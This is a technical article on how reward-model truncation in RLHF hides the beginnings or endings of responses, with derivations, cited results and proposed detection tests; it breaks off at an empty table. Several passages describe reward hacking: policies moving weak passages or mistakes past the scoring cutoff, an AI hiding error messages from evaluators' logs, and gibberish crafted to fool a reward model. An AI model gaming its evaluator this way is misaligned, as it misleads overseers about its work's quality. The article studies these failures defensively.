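| SHP | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

Reward models trained on the first halves of responses were about as accurate as those trained on full responses, and with the RLHFlow data they were 6 points more accurate. Accuracy fell when only a third or a quarter of each response remained.

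Qi and colleagues' explanation is that the features that make one response better than another are mostly near the start. Their example is the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Both sample responses state an answer in the first sentence, so the explanation that follows adds little to the comparison.

They also trained separate reward models for four qualities that UltraFeedback rates, and measured accuracy on UltraFeedback itself.

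| Quality | Full | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89% | 90% | 90% | 87% | 82% | 73% |
| Honesty | 87% | 88% | 87% | 84% | 79% | 76% |
| Instruction following | 91% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Truthfulness | 85% | 84% | 84% | 83% | 81% | 64% |

DPO gave a similar result. After training on the first half of each Skywork response, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 25.19% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The rate was 24.90% after training on full responses and 21.13% after training on the first quarter, which is slightly worse than the 21.45% the model scored before DPO.

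Researchers trying to save compute have studied whether partial scores predict final ones, because software could then abandon weak responses early. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) reports that the two correlate positively among responses to the same prompt. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), the score of the first 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.81 with the score of the full response. In a test on 50 prompts in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), the correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that in mathematics, software can use a reward model that scores reasoning steps to reject weak attempts after 32 to 64 tokens with negligible risk.

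These correlations are less reassuring than they look. At a correlation of 0.81, a straight-line prediction from the partial score explains about 66% of the variation in final scores (0.81 squared), which leaves a third to the rest of the response. The correlation is also somewhat inflated, because some responses in *InCo-DPO* had fewer than 100 tokens and so had identical partial and final scores.

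### What shortened training data can show

In their RewardBench experiments, Qi and colleagues shortened the reward models' training text and left the test responses whole. A truncating pipeline often does the reverse, training on complete responses and scoring incomplete ones. A model trained on the first halves of responses still reads the last paragraph of every RewardBench response, and it can penalize a mistake there if it has learned from openings what mistakes look like. The experiment therefore shows where these datasets hold their evidence about preferences, but it does not show that late errors are harmless or that a reward model does not need the text that contains them.

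Qi and colleagues removed a proportion of each response, so the longer of two responses stayed longer, and a reward model that had learned to favor length could still favor the longer one. A scoring limit instead cuts two overlong responses to the same length. It can also remove far more than half of a response. In the running example, a 6,000-token response keeps only 29% of its text.

RewardBench totals hide large changes in the separate categories. When the Skywork training responses were half as long, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.2% on ordinary chat and rose from 70.4% to 77.7% on reasoning, while the total barely moved. With the RLHFlow data, accuracy on reasoning rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall gain. Qi and colleagues suggest that shortening removes noise from the data. That may be right, but the model trained on full responses was not far above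 guessing on reasoning, so it had a lot of room to improve.

Some of these changes are probably chance. As the Skywork responses got shorter, accuracy on reasoning went from 70.4% to 77.7%, 81.0%, 70.6% and then 74.5%. There is no obvious reason why training on the first third of each response should give lower reasoning accuracy than training on the first quarter.

In one experiment, Qi and colleagues did shorten the text that they scored. They calculated the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model on openings of different lengths and compared the results with the preference labels. Agreement was already high for openings, but it rose as more of each response was included. (The UltraFeedback results may belong here too. The paper describes them as training on shortened data, but the table's caption refers to evaluation on shortened data.)

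Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses produces "shallow alignment", which improves benchmark results but may move models further from what people value. They think training should consider the full response.

### How much the second half adds

Ordinary reward models score unfinished text unreliably, and *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that these scores may be arbitrary. A model that gives meaningful scores to partial responses is therefore better for measuring how much the rest of a response affects the score.

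Nikulkov tested two such designs on the same Skywork data: reward models trained to predict the final score at every token, and DPO-style models whose implicit reward adds up over tokens.

| Reward model | Full response | First half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the final score, Qwen3 32B | 93.6% | 88.9% | 4.7 points |
| Predicts the final score, Qwen3 14B | 93.6% | 88.7% | 4.9 points |
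| Predicts the final score, Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5% | 84.7% | 7.8 points |
| DPO-style, Qwen3 32B | 82.6% | 78.3% | 4.3 points |
| DPO-style, Qwen3 14B | 83.4% | 79.7% | 3.7 points |
| DPO-style, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 79.8% | 4.6 points |

The two designs differ by about 10 points in overall accuracy, but in both, reading the second half usually adds roughly 5 points. The smallest models of the first design lost up to 29 points without it, probably because they had not learned to predict the final score well. So the first half is usually enough to determine which response ranks higher, as Qi and colleagues found. But a net loss of 5 points means that for at least one pair in 20, a model ranked the responses correctly with the second half and incorrectly without it.

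Nikulkov's method also makes clear what a score for an opening can represent. Training pushes the output after k tokens toward the expected final score, given the text so far:

r(x, y₁…yₖ) ≈ E[ r(x, y) | x, y₁…yₖ ]

The rest of a particular response then changes the score by

r(x, y) − E[ r(x, y) | x, y₁…yₖ ]

The difference between the full response's score and a perfect score for its opening is zero by definition when averaged over all the ways the response might continue. This is true even if half of the continuations are excellent and half are dangerous. For a single response, though, the difference can be as large as the range of scores allows.

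Nikulkov points out that the expected score also depends on which model writes the continuation. In a preference dataset, responses that open well also tend to end well because the same writer produced both parts. That correlation could weaken in a policy trained on scores that never reflect its endings.

Very short openings are much less informative. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary reward models the openings of both responses in each pair from Anthropic's dialogue data. The models preferred the response labeled better 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. Unfamiliarity with unfinished text is only part of the reason. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, used as stand-ins for human judges, also matched the labels for the full responses less than 65% of the time after 50 tokens.

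*TreeBoN* (2024) likewise found that an ordinary reward model's scores fluctuated from sentence to sentence, and warned that a response with a low partial score can still end with a very high one. Software that rejects responses early would discard such a response.

### Text that a reward model barely uses

Dou and colleagues removed half of the context with almost no loss of accuracy, but they never shortened the response. Their experiment therefore did not directly test the effect of cutting off the end of a response.

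An experiment in which removing text changes little can be misread, as Dou and colleagues' measurements of the reward model's attention, the weight the network gives each token, illustrate. Depending on the layer, 60% to 89% of the attention went to two special tokens, one at the start of the input and one between the context and the response. The response received 6% to 20%, and the context 5% to 22%.

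Other results support their view that this is a defect. On a separate benchmark, the reward model attended more to the context in the pairs it judged correctly. When they trained a reward model to attend to the relevant parts of the context, its average accuracy on four unfamiliar tests rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. A summarization policy trained with this model won 62% of its comparisons with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model and lost 29%.

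The context was therefore useful, although removing half of it had barely affected the original model. The same could be true of the endings of responses. If a reward model makes little use of the last page of a response, cutting that page will hardly change its scores, even if the page matters to readers.

### Errors that come late

The clearest evidence that endings can matter comes from mathematics. Xu and colleagues also had reward models choose among solutions with the first or last half of the steps removed. The table shows the average share of problems solved across four benchmarks.

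| Solutions from | Reward model | No selection | Full solutions | First half removed | Last half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B math model, 16 attempts | Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 66.4% | 64.5% |
| 7B math model, 16 attempts | Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| 1B general model, 8 attempts | Llama 8B, trained on outcomes | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% |
| 1B general model, 8 attempts | Llama 8B, trained on steps | 24.8% | 33.0% | 30.8% | 29.7% |

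Removing the last half of each solution eliminated almost all of the reward model's benefit for the math model, but most of the benefit remained for the weaker general model. The gains for the math model are only 2 to 3 points, so the exact proportions are uncertain. A plausible explanation is that a weak model often goes wrong early, so the first half of a solution is enough to separate good attempts from bad ones, while a stronger model more often starts well and makes its mistakes later. If this is right, truncation will hide more of the differences between good and bad attempts as policies improve.

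Nikulkov gives an example of a response whose only fault is at the end. The prompt asks for the first 10 Fibonacci numbers, and the response lists them correctly but then adds an eleventh. The reward model trained to predict the final score lowers its output when the list continues past the tenth number. If the response were truncated just after the tenth number, the reward model would receive a correct list with nothing to penalize.

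Long summaries may also get less reliable toward the end. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided summaries into five equal parts and used an automatic check to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the source supported the statements in each part. When Llama 3.1 8B summarized documents of about 8,000 tokens, the five parts scored 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini also tended to do worst near the end, but Mistral-7B did not. In human-written news summaries, support dipped in the middle and then recovered. Newer models may behave differently from those tested.

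Cutting off the last fifth of those Llama summaries would remove their least accurate part, but it would raise the average support of the text the reward model receives only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.72.

There is less evidence about harmful content that follows a harmless opening. Qi and colleagues found that cutting each response in the Skywork training data to its first quarter lowered accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions only from 82.2% to 80.3%. But these questions mostly pair a refusal with an answer that complies, and a refusal is usually obvious from the first sentence. They do not test a response that opens with 1,728 tokens of sensible advice about storing household chemicals and ends with instructions for making a toxic gas. Right truncation would remove all of those instructions before the reward model scored the response.

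### A tail that raised the score by more than 20 points

The largest measured effect of a tail comes from an attack on a reward model. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to find meaningless text that gets high scores. In one version, Qwen3-8B wrote a response, and software turned it into gibberish by looking up its token numbers in the vocabulary of a Llama-based reward model. Reinforcement learning then trained Qwen3-8B to write responses whose gibberish versions scored highest.

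The target was the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. It gave reference answers from GPT-5 an average score of +17.48 and the gibberish an average of +33.64. Random tokens averaged −3.42, so the reward model did not score all nonsense highly.

Zhang and colleagues then cut the gibberish responses at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what was left. The shortest fragments had negative average scores, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was about +7 at 1,792 tokens and above +30 at 2,048. The last eighth of the text had therefore raised the score by more than 23 points, a lead large enough under the Bradley–Terry formula to make the higher-scoring response almost certain to be preferred.

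This shows that a good benchmark result does not limit how much the end of a response can change a score. It is weaker evidence about how much the end matters in ordinary writing. The length experiment tested one attack on one reward model, and it measured length in Qwen3-8B's tokens, which may not match the reward model's count. Training also rewarded responses only as Qwen3-8B wrote them, up to 2,048 tokens, so the attack was not trained to make shortened versions score well.

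In this case, reading the tail made the score a worse measure of quality. A reward model limited to the first 1,792 tokens would have correctly ranked the gibberish below GPT-5's answers. Truncation would not be a dependable defense, though, because an attacker who trained against the truncated scores would search for patterns that work within the limit.

### Why benchmark averages miss the fault

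A reward model can have high average accuracy and still be unable to detect anything wrong with the ends of long responses. Let s be the share of pairs in a benchmark with a response that exceeds the scoring limit, and d the share of those pairs in which the tail decides which response is better. Let a be the reward model's accuracy on these decisive pairs when it reads the tails, and b its accuracy when it does not. If truncation does no other damage, the loss in overall accuracy is

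s · d · (a − b)

Since a is at most 1 and b is at least 0, the loss cannot exceed s · d. If every pair has an overlong response and 2% have a decisive tail, ignoring all the tails costs at most 2 points. That would require the reward model to go from getting every decisive pair right to getting every one wrong. If it instead went from 90% to guessing, the loss would be

0.02 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.008

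or 0.8 points. RewardBench's maintainers consider an error of 1% to 3% unavoidable in this kind of measurement, so a loss of that size would be easy to dismiss as noise.

Truncation lowers the score even less when most responses are short. If every response in a benchmark fits, the loss is zero, however badly the pipeline handles long ones. If 5% of pairs have an overlong response and the tail is decisive in a tenth of those, truncation can lower the score by at most half a point. If the same reward model then scores a chatbot that writes long reports, and 80% of pairs have an overlong response, the same share of decisive tails can lower the score by up to 8 points.

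Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally, so preferring a slightly duller poem costs as much as missing a dangerous instruction.

A small loss in accuracy can matter more when software uses the scores to choose the best of many responses. Suppose 2% of a policy's responses open well but end with a serious error, and the software picks the highest-scoring of 16. If the reward model reads only the openings, and those of the flawed responses look no better or worse than the rest, the software will pick a flawed response about 2% of the time. If the reward model also read the endings and reliably penalized the error, the software would pick a flawed response only when all 16 were flawed, which would almost never happen.

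Reporting accuracy on the decisive pairs separately makes the problem visible. In a benchmark of 3,000 pairs, 2% is 60 pairs. If accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%, the reward model gets 30 right instead of 54, a drop far too large to be noise even in such a small group. Ordinary preference data doesn't label these pairs, so a developer has to find or construct them, for example by planting the same error at different positions in a response.

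## What training does to text the reward model never reads

Benchmark responses are fixed, but a policy in training changes what it writes, and where in the response it writes it, according to the scores. The harm from truncation therefore also depends on how training affects text that the reward model never reads. For right truncation, a few lines of algebra give the average effect. There are few experiments, and their evidence is indirect.

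### The average update to the tail is zero

Let k be the number of response tokens that the reward model reads, and count the end token as part of the response. Under right truncation, the score depends only on the first k tokens, so we can write it as g(y₁…yₖ), or g for short. The basic policy-gradient method raises the average score by following

∇E[g] = E[g · ∇log π(y | x)]

Like the implicit reward in DPO, this splits into one term per token:

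∇E[g] = Σₜ E[g · ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

Now take a token in the tail, so that t > k, and suppose that everything before it is already written. That text includes all of the first k tokens, so g is now a fixed number and comes out of the average:

E[g · ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) | y₁…yₜ₋₁] = g · Σᵥ π(v) · ∇log π(v)

Here v runs over every token that could come next, and π(v) is its probability given the text so far. Since π(v) · ∇log π(v) equals ∇π(v), and the probabilities always add up to 1,

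Σᵥ π(v) · ∇log π(v) = ∇ Σᵥ π(v) = ∇1 = 0

The score therefore contributes nothing, on average, to the update at any position in the tail.

Individual updates still change the probability of text the reward model never reads. Suppose the policy writes an opening that scores one point above average, then a conclusion that is correct with probability 0.8 and wrong with probability 0.2. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of the correct conclusion, sampling the correct one pushes that parameter up by 0.2 and sampling the wrong one pushes it down by 0.8. A wrong conclusion sampled after a good opening therefore becomes more likely, but the average push is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the reward model read the conclusion, and the advantage was +1 for a correct one and −1 for a wrong one, the average push would be 0.32 toward the correct one.

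*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves a more general result: a token position contributes to the update only to the extent that the choice of token there changes the expected score. Young uses this result to explain why safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, which often determine whether the response is a refusal. In that setting, whether the opening determines the harm is an empirical question. With truncation, the score depends by construction only on the text before the cutoff, even if all of the harm comes after it.

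*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training robots, proves that once a failure is certain, removing later actions from the update leaves the update's average unchanged and does not increase its variance. By the same reasoning, a developer who has to cut the end of a response could leave the tail tokens out of the reward part of the update to reduce the leftover noise.

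### When the result is not exact

The derivation assumes that the score does not depend on the length of the tail. A length penalty or masking overlong responses breaks this assumption. Subtracting a group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation does not break it, because both are computed from scores that depend only on text the reward model read.

The original version of GRPO divides each response's update by its length, which does affect the unread text. Suppose an opening has an advantage of −1, and the policy then either stops at 2,000 tokens or continues to 4,000. Training pushes down each token of the shorter response with a weight of 1/2,000 and each token of the longer one with a weight of 1/4,000. It discourages stopping twice as strongly as continuing, so the policy learns to write longer tails after bad openings. After good openings, it learns to stop sooner. The theorem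 by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues rules out this effect by requiring that the retained text determine the token counts. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on AI-written code, cites a finding that GRPO artificially lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones.

PPO and GRPO also use clipping, which limits how much one batch of responses can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that clipping can make a policy's word choices more or less varied even when the reward is random. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with coin flips as rewards. Its output became less varied with clipping and more varied without it, although clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. The reward model's score is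 similarly unrelated to the choice of tokens in a tail it doesn't read, so training could make tails more or less varied even though the score rewards neither change.

In PPO, if an inaccurate critic's predictions rise and fall as the policy writes the tail, the policy may also receive credit or blame for tokens that could not have changed the score.

### What shapes the tail instead

The penalty for drifting from the starting model, called the reference model here, still applies to every token. With a positive price β, the policy that best balances score against drift has a known form:

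π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(g / β)

Since g depends only on the first k tokens, the exponential factor is the same for every way of continuing them. It cancels, which leaves

π*(tail | x, first k tokens) = π_ref(tail | x, first k tokens)

In the ideal case, the policy writes an optimized opening and then continues exactly as the reference model would have. The tail may be fine if the reference model already writes good conclusions, but RLHF does not correct a tendency to make arithmetic mistakes late in a response. Some training runs, including Chen and colleagues', set β to zero, so nothing keeps the tail close to what the reference model would write.

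A real network uses the same weights at every position, so training on the opening also changes the tail. Young calls these changes incidental and proves that they are uncorrelated with expected harm, but the proof defines harm as the quantity being scored. With a truncated reward model, the proof shows only that the changes are uncorrelated with the score of the opening, and the quality of the tail could improve or get worse.

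Two experiments suggest that improvements carry over to the rest of a response. *PS-PPO* (Hwang and Kim, 2026) trained math models on responses of up to 1,024 tokens and included a baseline that updated the policy on only the first 512. Averaged over six benchmarks, a Llama model's score rose from 21.2% to 23.1% with these partial updates and to 23.6% with ordinary GRPO. A Qwen math model's score rose from 32.9% to 34.8% with partial updates and to 36.0% with GRPO. Partial updates achieved more than half of GRPO's gain for both models. But the reward came from checking the final answer, so it still reflected the ending even though the update skipped it.

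In the other experiment, Qi and colleagues trained a model with DPO on the first halves of responses and got about the same win rate as with full responses. The endings had no influence on that training. But DPO learned from a fixed set of responses, so the policy could not learn by trial and error to raise its score by moving weak passages past the cutoff.

A reward model that read the whole response would supply the missing signal for the tail, but the effect on the tail could still be small. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training changes late positions only weakly, whatever its objective, because late tokens mostly follow from early ones.

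### Postponing a weak passage

Training rewards a good opening, and one way to improve an opening is to move its worst part into the tail, even though training doesn't reward the tail for being bad. Suppose a reward model reads only the first 1,728 tokens of each response, scores a good opening 3, and subtracts two points if it finds a weak passage. A response with a good opening and one weak passage then scores 1 if the passage falls within those tokens and 3 if it comes after them.

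| Response | Score with the end cut | Score when read in full |
|---|---|---|
| Weak passage at token 600 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak passage at token 2,200 | 3 | 1 |
| No weak passage | 3 | 3 |

When the end of a response is cut off, training rewards moving a weak passage past the cutoff as much as removing it. Which becomes more common depends on how often the policy already does each. Suppose the policy initially puts the passage before the cutoff in 50% of responses, puts it after the cutoff in 40%, and omits it in 10%. If training eliminates the first kind and the other two keep their four-to-one ratio, 80% of responses will have the passage after the cutoff and 20% won't have it. If a response scores 1 when the reward model reads the passage and 3 when it doesn't, the average score in the training log rises from 2 to 3. If the reward model had read every response in full, the average would have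 risen only from 1.2 to 1.4.

The same incentive can be useful. A policy might learn to give its answer first and leave minor details for later, which many readers would prefer.

The closest formal work is *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), which studies RLHF when the evaluator sees only part of what an AI system does. In one example, the system runs commands and a person judges it from a log file. The system can add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the evaluator thinks such hiding is unlikely enough, RLHF favors it. The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which the system accepts worse results to make its good work visible. A reward model trained only on complete responses is probably easy to mislead with hidden errors, because it has had no reason to learn that text might be missing.

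Leaving text unread can also protect it from reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the response. *SuperHF* (2023) reports that small chatbots in training sometimes continued past their answers with invented turns in which the user and the assistant thanked each other. *SuperHF* removed this extra text before scoring because it was often "rife with reward hacking". It also removed the text from the output, whereas an ordinary scoring limit leaves it there.

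### When the beginning is cut

The derivation does not cover left truncation. An unread opening still influences the later text, which the reward model does read. Training can therefore reward an opening for leading to a high-scoring ending, but not for being correct.

The policy also controls how much of its response the reward model reads. For a response of n tokens and a scoring limit of L, left truncation removes the first n − L tokens of the response once n exceeds L. It hides a mistake at token t completely when

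n ≥ L + t

Suppose the scoring limit is 2,048 tokens and the prompt and template take up 320. A 1,700-token answer with a serious mistake at token 400 fits, and it scores 1. If the policy adds a fluent 748-token summary, the response grows to 2,448 tokens and the reward model receives only the last 2,048, which all come after the mistake. If that part scores 3, the policy has gained two points by writing more, without correcting the mistake.

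As the response grows from 1,728 to 2,048 tokens, truncation removes the question but leaves the mistake, so the score could fall before it rises. A policy that lengthens its responses gradually might never get past this dip. But Dou and colleagues found that their reward model lost little accuracy until most of the context was gone, so the dip may be shallow for some reward models.

### Why responses grow toward the limit

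These incentives matter only if responses become long enough to be cut, and many do, because reward models often prefer longer text. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the first thorough measurement of this effect in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets, then compared the scores of responses of similar length before and after training to see how much of the improvement was not due to length. They also trained policies that were rewarded only for how close a response came to a target length. An automated judge compared each trained policy with its starting model.

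| Dataset | Average length before PPO | Average length after PPO | Score gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the higher score came from longer responses. Singhal and colleagues think length explains less of the gain on Stack partly because those responses were already close to the generation limit. The remedies they tried, including penalizing length and leaving long responses out of training, usually reduced the growth in length, but responses still became longer than before PPO.

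Newer papers still report this bias. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, particularly length, the most common form of reward hacking. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a length correction that raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary reward model chose correctly 80% of the time when the preferred response was longer and 59% when it was shorter.

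But the bias varies with response length and between reward models. In the published version of the same work, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) report that scores rise steeply with length among short responses, level off among longer ones, and sometimes fall slightly at the longest lengths. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), which used grade-school math problems, an older reward model chose correctly 84% of the time when the right answer was wordy and 50% when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the right answer was concise. One of them, from AllenAI, chose correctly 81% of the time with concise right answers and 56% with wordy ones.

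Responses can also grow because longer ones get better results. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a language model trained on programming problems wrote longer and longer responses until 11% to 28% reached the generation limit of 64K tokens. When its developers raised the limit to 128K, fewer than 0.1% were cut off, and the model's results continued to improve.

Right truncation limits how much a reward model can reward length. If only 1,728 tokens of the response fit, a 3,000-token response cannot score higher than a 2,000-token one for being longer, because the model receives only the first 1,728 tokens of each. The score can still reward the policy for not stopping before that point. Past token 1,728, the zero-gradient result also applies to the end token, so the score gives the policy no training signal about when to stop. The policy may also learn to write at length on short prompts and do the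 same on long ones, where less of the response fits.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a policy against a reward model that cuts off the ends of the policy's responses and then examined those endings. The nearest case is a dispute about a paper reporting that RLHF teaches language models to mislead people. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in language models learn to mislead humans*, objects that the reward models worked from truncated and limited input, which the paper did not mention. The original researchers replied that human evaluators face similar limits. The critics expected the flaws to exaggerate the misleading behavior, and reran part of the study. With a newer base model and some minor fixes, the critique reports, the reward hacking disappeared. When the critics also fixed two bugs, RLHF appeared to greatly improve the model's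 real performance. Because they changed several things, the result does not show how much truncation contributed. It also provides no specific evidence about unread endings.

A direct test would be to train four copies of one policy on tasks that need answers of about 3,000 tokens, with a generation limit well above that. The reward model would score the whole response for the first copy, only the first 1,000 tokens for the second, only the first 2,000 for the third, and only the last 2,000 for the fourth. It should be trained to give a meaningful score at every token, as in Nikulkov's experiments, so that the effect of missing text isn't confused with the effect of taking a score at a token where the model wasn't trained to give one. Each version would need several runs because reinforcement learning results vary considerably between runs.

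Independent judges would then read the complete responses and grade the openings and endings separately. The researchers should also have the reference model write new endings for the trained policies' openings. If a policy trained on truncated scores writes endings no better than these, the derivation describes practice well. If its endings are as good as those of the policy trained on scores of full responses, carry-over makes up for the missing signal, and truncation is mostly harmless. If its endings are worse than the reference model's, that would mean training on openings had damaged them.

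To test whether the policy learns to postpone difficult work, the researchers would need tasks with a difficult part that can go anywhere in the answer, such as a calculation the policy often gets wrong. If the policy does postpone it, mistakes should cluster just after the reward model's cutoff, which is token 1,000 in one version and token 2,000 in another. They should not cluster there when the reward model reads the whole response. For the version whose reward model reads only the last 2,000 tokens, the researchers would check whether responses with early mistakes become longer than those without.

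## Tests that show which part of a response is scored

Developers don't need to train a policy to find out which part of a response a reward model scores. Some tests inspect the tokens that reach the model, and others change one part of the text and check whether the score changes. All of them should call the same scoring function as the training loop, with the same chat template, tokenizer, numerical precision and server options. A separate script that loads the reward model may truncate differently, so its results might not apply to the training run.

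### Counting tokens

The simplest test compares two token counts for each response. "Tokens sent" is the length of the whole text (prompt, template and response) in the reward model's tokenizer with truncation off. "Tokens read" is the number of tokens in the model's input, excluding padding. If the counts match, the software cut nothing. In the running example, 3,320 tokens were sent and 2,048 were read.

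The log should include both the share of responses cut and the share of response tokens removed, because these can differ considerably. Suppose the limit is 2,048 tokens. Three responses, of 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, each follow 320 tokens of prompt and template, and a fourth, of 3,000 tokens, follows 1,020. Right truncation cuts three of the four responses (75%) and removes 7,516 of the 13,500 response tokens (56%).

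A developer who doesn't know the scoring limit can often find it by plotting the "tokens read" figures. If, for example, many responses have a figure of exactly 2,048 and none have a higher one, the software is almost certainly truncating at 2,048 tokens.

A hidden limit in the tokenizer file, like the one in FriendliAI's example, can make both counts wrong in the same way. To avoid this, a developer can tokenize the text in pieces of a few hundred words and add up the counts. Splitting the text may change the total by a few tokens, but a hidden limit of 2,048 tokens won't affect such short pieces. Turning the model's input tokens back into text and reading the last line also helps.

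### The tail-swap test

A remote server may not reveal the tokens that its model receives, but a developer can still change the end of a response and compare the scores:

1. Choose a finished response well over the presumed limit, such as the 3,000-token mortgage answer.
2. Find a paragraph break after the presumed cutoff, for example at token 1,800, and keep everything before it.
3. Write three replacements for the rest, each with the same number of tokens as the original ending. One recommends the wrong mortgage, one contains harmful instructions, and one is nonsense.
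4. Score the original and the three altered versions.
5. Repeat the test with a 1,500-token response that fits within the limit, replacing its last 500 tokens.

If the software cuts the end, the four versions of the long response get the same score, while those of the short response get different scores. If the reward model receives the full text, the scores differ among the versions of each response. If the scores are the same even among the versions of the short response, the replacements are too weak for the test to show anything.

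The replacements need to be the same length because, under left truncation, a longer ending pushes more of the opening out of the input. That could change the score even if the new ending itself had no effect. Starting at a paragraph break matters because a tokenizer can merge characters where the old and new text meet, so an edit in the middle of a word can change the token before it.

Replacing text is also better than adding it, as an example from Nikulkov illustrates. When the question was what the capital of Italy is, the response "Rome" got the highest score. Adding "GA", which turns the answer into a city in the US state of Georgia, lowered the score. Adding a correct remark that Rome is known as the Eternal City also lowered it, although the score partly recovered once the remark was complete. If a test only adds text, a lower score could therefore come from the extra words rather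 than from an error.

Generative reward models need a different comparison because their scores are often coarse. A judge may give both versions 7 out of 10 even if it processed both endings. Developers can instead ask it to choose between the versions several times, in both orders. They can also put a random code word at the end of the response and ask the judge to repeat it.

### Noise in the scores

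A reward model can give different scores to identical text. RewardBench's maintainers scored five copies of one text in a single batch, using a reward model built on DeBERTa, an older Microsoft language model. According to Interconnects, the scores were −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the largest gap, 0.77, would mean a 68% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring copy to the lower-scoring one. The maintainers blamed the differences on how Hugging Face's library handles batches for DeBERTa. A different type of model, GPT-NeoX, gave all five copies −1.1133.

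With a model like the DeBERTa one, a tail-swap test that checked for exactly equal scores would usually find a difference even if truncation had removed every changed word. The developer would wrongly conclude that the model had scored the ending.

Smaller differences come from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes adding the same eight numbers in random orders and getting 102 different totals. The batch size can change the order of a model's calculations. Repeating the same batch normally gives exactly the same result, but on a shared server, other people's requests change the batch size.

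Paired tests should therefore keep the batch fixed. A developer can score a batch, replace one text with its edited version in the same row, and score the batch again. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a setting, still in beta, that makes results independent of batch size and request order. The setting may slow the server down. The tested models listed are all language models, so it is worth checking that the setting works with a particular reward model.

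Higher numerical precision also reduces variation in scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always choosing the most likely next token. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a math competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and zero in the 32-bit format FP32. Those models wrote long answers, in which one changed token can alter everything after it. A classifier reward model makes a single pass over fixed text, so rounding errors have less chance to build up. RewardBench's maintainers found that avoiding 16-bit numbers reduced the variation in reward scores but didn't eliminate it.

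Low precision can also hide a real effect. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625. If an ending lowers a score of 12 by 0.02, the score rounds back to 12 and the ending appears unread. Repeating the test in FP32 shows whether rounding hid the effect.

To measure the noise, a developer can score the same unedited text about 20 times, batched as in the real comparison. If every score is identical, any change after an edit means the edited text affected the score. If the scores vary, the largest difference between them is a rough noise floor, and smaller changes in a single comparison mean little.

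Averaging over many responses makes smaller effects visible. If s is the standard deviation of the difference between two scores of the same text, and m is the number of responses, the smallest average effect that the test can reliably detect is about

3 · s / √m

The five DeBERTa scores have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.44. The test could detect an average change of 0.13 with 100 responses and 0.04 with 1,000, but only if the noise averages out. The first DeBERTa score was about 0.6 higher than any of the others, so if the original text were always in the first row, more data would not remove the error.

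### The depth sweep

In a depth sweep, the developer inserts the same flaw at different points in a response to find where it stops affecting the score. For the mortgage answer, the flaw could be a 40-token sentence claiming that the payments on a fixed-rate loan rise every year. At each point, the developer compares the score with the one the response gets when a correct sentence of the same length replaces the flawed one, so that only the error differs.

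Suppose a developer runs this sweep on 100 responses of 3,000 tokens, with a scoring limit of 2,048 tokens and a noise floor of 0.02. The prompt and template take up 320 tokens. The developer then adds 200 tokens of harmless text to the prompt and repeats the sweep. The table gives invented but plausible results for right truncation.

| Position of the flaw in the response | Average change, 320-token prompt | Average change, 520-token prompt |
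|---|---|---|
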